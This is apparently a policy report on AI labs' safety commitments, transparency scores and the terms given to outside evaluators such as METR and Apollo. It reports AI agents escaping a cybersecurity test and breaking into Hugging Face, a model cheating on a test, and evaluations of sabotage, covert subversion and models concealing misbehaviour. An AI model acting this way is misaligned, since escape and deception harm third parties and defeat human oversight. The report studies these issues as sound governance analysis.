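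Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The companies were also less open about these changes than about improvements. In their accounts of the revisions, they left 70 per cent of the weakenings partly or wholly unidentified, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, removed the figure "2x" from its threshold for accelerated AI research but announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0. Its account of that revision omitted 27 of 86 significant changes.

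The 30 per cent figure is more reliable than the 64 per cent that Zhu reaches by adding the partly announced changes. Claude models did most of the coding, and only Zhu checked it by hand. When two other Claude models recoded a sample, they agreed with his codes 94 per cent of the time on whether a company had mentioned a change at all, but only 76 per cent of the time on whether it had announced the change fully or partly. A summary by theme can also be honest, even though it doesn't let a reader hold the company to the old wording.

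### Late, thin and missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental, although the public could already use the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Each company used its own classification of the release to excuse the late or missing document, and the White House text is narrow enough to allow this.

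xAI's case is harder to excuse. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although, as Stelling and colleagues point out, its draft framework had committed it to share evaluation results. A card followed in August. That month xAI also published the final version of its framework, which no longer contained the specific capability thresholds of the draft. Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests had exceeded the draft's limits. A draft binds nobody very firmly, but an outsider who had planned to hold Grok 4 to those limits no longer had a current text to point to.

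Makers of image and video generators publish even less. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, a 2026 paper on child sexual abuse imagery, reviews the public documents for 14 widely used generators. It lists Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma among those with no public card. Of the generators that had one, only OpenAI's two Sora models had sections on child safety and abuse imagery. The paper notes that a company may have safeguards it has not documented.

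Almost all popular models that anyone can download have a model card, but the cards often lack safety information. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) covers the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. All but two had a card, but only 376 had fields specifically about safety. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of 100 model cards, shows a similar pattern. Over 90 per cent covered the technical categories, but often fewer than half covered the categories most critical to safety. Most people who upload models have signed no commitment, so these figures show common practice rather than broken promises.

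### Did companies become less open in 2025?

The longest-running measurement is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. Companies can score up to 100 points for disclosing how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and fell to 41 in 2025, and concludes that the earlier progress has deteriorated.

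Much of the change in Foundation Model Transparency Index scores has other causes. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to write reports, which the companies used to release new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) presented the rise as a sign that the index, along with other pressures, was making companies more open. Half of the companies that took part in 2024 did not submit a report in 2025.

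The group of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the index in 2025, averaging about 21 points. Wan and colleagues scored nine companies in both years and give exact changes for eight of them. Those eight lost just under 6 points on average, while the headline figure fell by 17, so a large part of the apparent decline comes from the change in which companies were scored. Changes among the eight varied widely. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16, while Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14.

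Even those figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers changed most of the indicators. Of the 100 indicators, 9 stayed the same, 55 were new, and 36 were altered, split or merged versions of old ones. The researchers deliberately made several indicators stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for almost any description of its model's abilities, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Some of the remaining fall must come from these stricter indicators, though the published averages do not show how much.

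Individual disclosures that companies stopped making are better evidence that they really became less open. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (word fragments), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power. In 2025 neither company disclosed the same fact about its newer model. Meta still named the type of chip it used but no longer gave the number. These examples all concern the resources used to build a model, so they show companies guarding commercial information more closely but are weak evidence about safety reporting.

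A few indicators are more informative about safety than the total score. Twelve of the thirteen companies in the 2025 index published tests of what their models can do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Google, whose entry was Gemini 2.5, was not among them. Five companies named the outsiders they had hired to assess risks. Three published evidence on whether their safeguards work, and only IBM released a risk evaluation that outsiders could repeat.

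### School grades and a G7 questionnaire

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their overall safety practices. For the summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, and a panel of seven researchers and policy experts used the evidence to grade them. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

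Compared with the winter 2025 edition, OpenAI fell from a C+, xAI and DeepSeek fell from a D to an F, and Meta rose from a D. These changes are a poor guide to disclosure because the institute added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, so a company's grade could fall even if it published no less than before. A better guide is the panel's separate grade for sharing information, on which Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+, and the other five a D or D-. No company did worse on this grade than it did overall, so the panel considers the companies at least as good at informing the public as at the practices they disclose.

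One indicator in that part of the index is whether a company reports under the Hiroshima Process of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies. In 2023, the process produced a voluntary code of conduct with eleven commitments. In February 2025, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, opened a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations reported in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese firms. Identical questions make companies easier to compare than system cards do, but each company still describes itself and decides how much detail to give.

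### How far to trust the scores

The table sets the four sets of scores side by side. They use different scales and cover different periods.

| Company | White House commitments, to December 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Transparency, 2025, out of 100 (Wan and colleagues) | Content of safety framework, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall safety grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
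| OpenAI | 83% | 35 | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 46 | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 41 | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | Declined to take part | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 31 | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 39 | 18% | Not graded |
| IBM | 53% | 95 | Not scored | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 14 | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | 18 | No framework | F |

OpenAI kept 83 per cent of its promises by Wang and colleagues' count and scored 35 out of 100 in Wan and colleagues' assessment. These results can both be right because the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues gave a point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Wan and colleagues asked for particular facts, many of which no company had promised to reveal.

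IBM's 95 is the highest score ever on the transparency index, but it is for Granite 3.3, which belongs to a family of small models. IBM put the total cost of one of them at about $10 million. A company has less to lose by describing a model like that than by describing one at the frontier, and the public benefits less from the description. IBM's score proves that a company can answer nearly all the questions, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI or Google could do so with as little to lose.

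Rankings also depend on which documents the scorers read. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. The SaferAI team looked only at the text of the frameworks, and Meta's describes threat scenarios in more detail than Google DeepMind's. AI Lab Watch covers a broader range of safety practices.

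All of these scores, except parts of the Future of Life Institute's, are based on what companies have made public, and a company could be safer or more dangerous than its documents suggest. Stelling and colleagues concede that they may underrate a company that manages risk well but documents little of it, and overrate one that writes a good framework but does not follow it. They argue that companies should publish these commitments anyway, and that a framework that looks inadequate on paper probably describes inadequate risk management. That presumption is reasonable for a company's policy but weaker for a particular model, because a framework contains no test results.

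The effort a company puts into reporting also matters a great deal. In the 2025 transparency index, companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers had to compile. Part of the gap exists because the companies released facts that nobody outside could have found, and part reflects which companies choose to take part. On six indicators where a point requires something already public, such as downloadable weights or terms of use, the companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5, so the first group was already more open, but not twice as open.

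A longer report can also score higher without telling the public much more. Wan and colleagues gave companies sample answers for the first time in 2025, and almost all of IBM's disclosures followed the format of the samples. They also award a point when a company says it lacks a figure and names the supplier that has it, so a company can get the point for energy use while the amount stays unknown. After seeing their provisional scores, companies corrected or added to their answers and gained almost 10 points on average. The researchers regard this exchange as a benefit because it brings out new information, and they note that the longer answers addressed their criteria more directly. Still, a rise in a company's score may partly reflect its staff learning how the index works.

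The Future of Life Institute fills gaps in the public record with a survey on topics such as whistleblowing policies and the use of unreleased models. Five of the nine companies answered it: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. The indicators for information sharing include answering the survey and endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A company can therefore lose credit for disagreeing with the institute, however much it publishes. Readers cannot tell how much difference this made, because the panel members choose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential.

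The scorers have other interests too, most of which they declare. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, and then ranked it third of twelve. Rishi Bommasani, a leader of the transparency index and an author of the White House study, also helped write the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Kevin Klyman, who worked on both papers, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised that year's scores. None of this shows that a score is wrong, and the SaferAI and White House teams publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether G42 deserved its ranking.

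Companies have mostly responded to the transparency index by defending their decisions not to disclose information. Anthropic wrote that the information for 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons, saying that details of training data could help someone corrupt it and that details of computing power and model design could help competitors copy its work. Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia and four others declined to take part in 2025. One of them said that it was not an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency did not suit a business selling to other companies, and a third that its staff were too busy. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which weakens the second reason.

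## On what terms do outside evaluators see the evidence?

Public scorecards measure what companies choose to publish. Evaluators who work with a company can see more, but the company decides whether to give them access, what to show them and, often, what they may publish.

An investigation at OpenAI shows how much these terms matter. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigate. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*, the researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Even then they could not read everything themselves.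 Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered them much less reliable than human researchers. After only two days, they would have had worse data and less time to check it.

### Who pays, and who depends on whom

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to please it. METR avoids this problem by taking no payment for its risk assessments, though it accepts free access to models, as it discloses in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR has other funding, and its *Updates* page lists about $71 million in commitments over six months, announced in August 2026.

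But METR still needs developers to give it access, and it has been open about how this affects its work. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. It offered the participating companies a "silent exit option", set a fairly high bar for challenging their redactions, and avoided inviting comparisons between them. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also sent the companies a draft a week before publication, to notify them rather than to ask for their approval.

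Similar pressures affected the Hugging Face investigation. METR and Redwood told readers that their drafting and redactions reflected a worry about deterring other developers from inviting evaluators in after a serious incident. They stood by their findings in both cases. A rule against fees or shareholdings would not have covered these pressures, because the evaluators depended on the companies for access, not money.

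### Anthropic's rules for reviewers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets rules for outside review of the company's risk reports. The company describes the practice as an experiment, since no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. A review is compulsory only if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and the public version is "significantly redacted". A report counts as significantly redacted if the cuts remove so much important information that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. Any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a report meets this condition.

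Anthropic had judged that none of the models in its August 2026 report crossed that threshold, so the rules did not require it to commission METR's reviews of the report unless the trust had asked for them. A review requested by the trust may also be private.

Anthropic promises to choose reviewers who know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, for example because a model pretends to share its makers' goals. It says reviewers should also have reasons to be candid. For example, a reviewer should not be a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. A team could still meet this condition if most of its income came from those companies.

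The rules on personal conflicts are stricter. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and anyone above them in the organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. None of those people may be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone at Anthropic. The company consults its board on the choice and needs the trust's approval. Anthropic draws up the list of candidates, so the trust can reject a weak reviewer, but the policy gives it no power to appoint a tougher one.

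Reviewers receive the report within a week of its submission to the board and the trust. Anthropic may split the chapters among several reviewers, but each chapter must go to at least one of them, with only the cuts needed to comply with the law or protect the company's legal rights. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report. METR published its reviews of two chapters of the August report on 20 October and 5 November, 67 and 83 days after the report came out. Those reviews were probably not compulsory, so the 30-day deadline may not have applied, but readers waited more than two months for an outside opinion on models already in use.

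The reviewer must address whether the report has enough information to assess the risks, how strong its reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees and what would reduce the risks further. The reviewer must also judge whether Anthropic's stated reasons for its redactions are sound, whether the redactions balance the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of the redacted material bears on a disagreement. By answering that last question, the reviewer can warn readers that important evidence is missing without revealing what it is.

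Reviewers may not disclose confidential information, which includes a model's design, cost and size. Otherwise they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Anthropic also promises to commission an outsider, roughly once a year, to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This check is the closest thing to an audit in the policy, but it does not cover whether the company's decisions were right.

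### From testing before release to working inside

For several years, outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI has given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of deception, offensive hacking and other dangerous abilities. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes advice from ARC, METR's predecessor, that a reliable judgement of GPT-4 would need experiments on the final version and some further training by ARC. METR described the exercises of that period as informal and did not yet have formal agreements guaranteeing it access.

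Access then widened in 2025, when Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees for its review of a pilot risk report by the company (METR, 2025). But METR thought that no test before release could answer some questions. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that it might become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. An evaluator would have to study the company's internal systems to tell real improvement from better concealment.

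This is the case for an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with almost the same access as an employee. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies take in such evaluators and let them publish their main findings without editorial control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched the pledge on 12 September. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him as offering evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI also endorsed editorial independence for evaluators, but it wanted companies and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing began. That condition is in tension with employee-like access, since an employee can follow up a suspicion that no prior agreement covered.

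Anthropic set out its terms on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can publicly object to the redactions. Evaluators in the highest tier have similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

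Six METR staff are in the highest tier, with company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, summarising a TechCrunch report, gives the same three as examples of what Anthropic can cut from METR's reports. It adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

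Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. The access is similar, but a bank does not choose its regulator and cannot dismiss the inspectors, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no regulator requires it to keep METR on.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. It is in the lowest tier, and its terms are tighter than those in Anthropic's own policy, which lets reviewers publish anything that is not confidential. The review of that chapter was not compulsory. If it had been, a review that needed Anthropic's approval would not have met the policy's standard. Anthropic told Reuters that it requires approval only for evaluators who are new to working with it, and that it may expand SecureBio's rights after this review. The first embedded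 evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. When Anthropic named it in September, the two had not yet settled what Faculty could see or publish.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and the research groups Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The company promised them some of the resources its own researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Each evaluator gets the parts that it and OpenAI agree its task requires.

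Apollo has the most fully described task, and thezvi quotes its terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward such subversion, that the models do not engage in it under demanding tests, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

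OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it selects the employees Apollo may interview. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan evadir controles* (2026) reports that Apollo's access is also limited to agreed models, periods and questions. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

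Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that a gap exists and roughly where it is, which is more than they learn from most redactions.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR will set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was narrower than METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, still depended on agreement on its scope.

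Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027. This would be closer to an audit than the first round because it would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. It will publish some findings, but mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire may still find it hard to assess a possible buyer impartially.

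The table compares the terms, including those of an earlier exercise in which METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring.

| Arrangement | Access | What the company can remove | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | Narrow investigation | Anything, through its power of approval | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, middle tier | More information than the lowest tier | Redactions that the evaluator can dispute in public | No approval needed |
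| Anthropic, highest tier (METR) | Close to that of its risk assessment staff | Narrowly defined redactions that METR can dispute in public | No approval needed |
| OpenAI, monitoring exercise, July–August 2026 (METR and Redwood) | Internal code, documents and some technical staff; visitors escorted | Sensitive information; evaluators could not independently disclose the cuts | Broad summary only |
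| OpenAI and Apollo, four months | Agreed models, periods and questions; approved staff | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect | Two reports |
| OpenAI and METR, from November 2026 | One large training run | Confidential information | After redaction |
| OpenAI and Transluce, six weeks | Selected models, alignment tests and approved researchers | Confidential information | Nothing on internal-only models |
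| OpenAI and Goodfire | Model internals and training runs | Confidential information | Some findings; main audience is OpenAI's staff |

The agreements fall short of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told WXPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. thezvi adds that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, but he calls the evaluators credible and their investigations valuable. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, objects that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an evaluator's team.

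OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. It also said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, but METR (2025) had already helped write AEF-1, a standard on independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. AEF-1 may not cover every problem that arises when outsiders work inside a company, but OpenAI could have used it as a starting point.

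Google, Meta and xAI signed a White House accord in September that calls for independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work. METR's *Featured Research* page names Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that have worked with METR on pilot risk assessments, and credits xAI with providing access to its models. All the reviews and model evaluations in METR's dated lists from August to early November 2026 concerned Anthropic or OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI may still have arrangements with other evaluators, or unannounced ones with METR.

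### What evaluators asked for

METR published a proposal on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its tiers. It wants developers to supply evidence on three questions: what internal incidents reveal about misalignment, whether an AI agent inside the company could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up research. On the first question, METR would also examine whether training might be suppressing signs of worse behaviour.

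METR's conditions include private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. When it needs to run experiments on unreleased models, it would ideally like the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same question. In a public letter, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, similarly ask for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

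Anthropic's agreement with METR meets much of this. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo meets the condition on transparency fairly well but not the one on private interviews. Apollo's researchers must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches them and is not on the approved list. This gives employees good reason not to try to report a problem confidentially.

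The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 describe how much confidence a finished audit can justify, and range from audits of limited duration to continuous verification. An evaluation could satisfy all of METR's conditions and still rank near the bottom of this scale. Apollo's four-month engagement and Transluce's six-week one are both short, with a scope agreed beforehand, and OpenAI's control over interviews and materials would make it hard for either evaluator to rule out deliberate concealment. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, so no company can be blamed for missing them. But a company also can't offer a favourable result from a pilot as proof that it has hidden nothing.

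### The fight over publication and the dismissals at OpenAI

Anthropic announced more generous terms in October than it had recently sought. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of these people said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

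Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports, only to have confidential information removed, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

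Anonymous sources carry limited weight alone, but other evidence supports the general picture. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic openly keeps the right to approve newcomers. When METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August, they accepted tighter limits than OpenAI's statement suggests. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had cut, though they expected more transparency in future work.

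The dispute sharpened when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had all been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation. According to thezvi, the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. In public, the researchers have mainly criticized the terms OpenAI offers evaluators. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the attack, wrote that Altman's pledge now looked like an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. Mikita Balesni described watching outside auditors bargain with OpenAI for small improvements in access. Balesni wrote that no colleague had a good answer when asked why such talks were necessary after a public promise of employee-like access.

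The three researchers know the arrangements from the inside, but they also have a grievance against the company. Apollo's published terms confirm several of the limits they criticize. The reason for the dismissals is harder to judge because it depends on what they shared, with whom, and whether they had permission. A company can legitimately dismiss someone for leaking secrets even if that person was also helping a safety investigation. thezvi points out that, whoever was right, employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outside evaluators may now say less in interviews, including approved ones.

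### Trade secrets, dangerous details and the need to check

Companies have reason to worry about leaks, because METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its staff could learn something at one that would be valuable to the other. Reuters reports that the parties discussed having company employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Observers would make frank conversations between evaluators and company staff less likely. A ban on simultaneous work is easier to defend, but the group of experts is small, and a ban would leave fewer of them available to each company.

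Evaluators can reduce the risk themselves. METR (2026) restricts most of its services to approved devices, and its researchers can read only the transcripts they have permission to see. Some risk remains, and METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

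Some information, such as the steps for making a pathogen, would be dangerous in anyone's hands, and the public doesn't need it to learn whether SecureBio agrees with Anthropic about the risk. Deciding what to publish about automated research is harder, because the same facts that show how close a model is to a dangerous threshold can help a competitor get there sooner. Anthropic cited the risk of helping competitors when it redacted METR's October assessment of the speed of Anthropic's research. METR could publish its estimate and disclose that cuts had been made, but outsiders could not retrace how it reached that number.

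A company's need for secrecy is a better reason to withhold evidence from the public than from an evaluator who is bound to confidentiality and works on the company's own computers. It is a poor reason to stop the evaluator from disclosing that something was cut and whether the cut matters, since a carefully worded notice need not reveal the secret. Anthropic's policy and Apollo's agreement both allow such notices, but the terms of OpenAI's summer monitoring exercise did not.

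Even with a notice, readers must trust the evaluator's account of what the hidden evidence shows. The more a company redacts, the more it matters who chose the evaluator and whether the evaluator relies on the company's goodwill. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

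## What have outside reviews found, and what did they change?

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since October 2025. It agreed with the company at first. Later it accepted a conclusion but rejected the evidence for it, and by November 2026 it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed one of the company's thresholds. Reviewers of OpenAI's models have mostly run tests, and they ran into different problems, including a model that cheated and safeguards that changed after the test.

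### Anthropic's sabotage reports

The first review concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing substantially to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what the public version would leave out. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the assessment.

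The assessment covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but Anthropic argued that it also applied to future models within a specified range. Agreeing with that argument means predicting that later models will resemble the ones METR knew about.

The review could not have affected the release of either model because both were already in use. Bowman and colleagues described the exercise as practice for possible future obligations under Anthropic's policy, and the company did add risk reports and outside review to that policy in 2026. METR's work may have shown that the arrangement was practical, but Anthropic was already considering it.

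Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) again read an unredacted text and published two reviews, one of the version dated 11 February and one of a version it received on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the March version. In the second review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

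The order of events suggests that Anthropic revised the report in response to METR's comments, although the two dated versions are not enough to prove which comment led to which change. Publishing both reviews was useful because, with only the second, the corrected report would have looked as if it had been sound from the start.

### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR made its sharpest criticism of Anthropic's reasoning in May 2026, in a review of one section of the February Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

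Much of the criticism concerned an internal survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed. Its own earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In summarising the results, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, which mattered more because the survey was small and made the evidence look slightly more reassuring than it was.

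METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had considered what would happen if a model fully automated research, but METR pointed out that AI could substantially speed up AI research before then, and that this could contribute to the same danger.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. That is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but part of it existed only because people had used the model for months. It could not have justified the conclusion when Anthropic published it.

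METR recommended a better survey and asked for other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report. In August, Anthropic published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research. This was closer to what METR had asked for, but Anthropic may have planned to publish it anyway.

Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in the section. But in its updated review, METR (2026) noted that the section relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. A company can therefore withhold a lot of evidence without redacting anything, by summarising it instead of publishing it. A reviewer who checks only the redactions will miss this.

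### A disagreement about speed

METR had much more information when it assessed the pace of Anthropic's research. The company gave it data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it from increasing further.

thezvi quotes METR's summary of its access. It included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trains them, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key employees. The interviews followed a scope agreed in advance that excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic also withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

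METR's main published evidence that the pace of progress had roughly doubled comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's best scores on this index have risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved this acceleration by expanding its training compute faster.

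There are two main reasons to doubt METR's result. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. The change could also look larger than it was if Anthropic had understated its earlier progress, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's staff also did not entirely agree with each other. But thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so the result is unlikely to reflect their hopes or assumptions.

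METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic also cut the detailed description of the data METR had seen, and METR published a summary in its place. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but warned that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the redacted material.

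Despite the redactions, readers can follow the argument from the index scores to the estimate of 1.9. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have far less information for assessing METR's finding that no significant bottleneck is likely to prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR itself was not confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

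METR also compared the August Risk Report with a private version, and judged that the public text "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example. Anthropic had said publicly only that AI was "not yet" doubling the speed of its research. Its central estimate of the speedup in the private version was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

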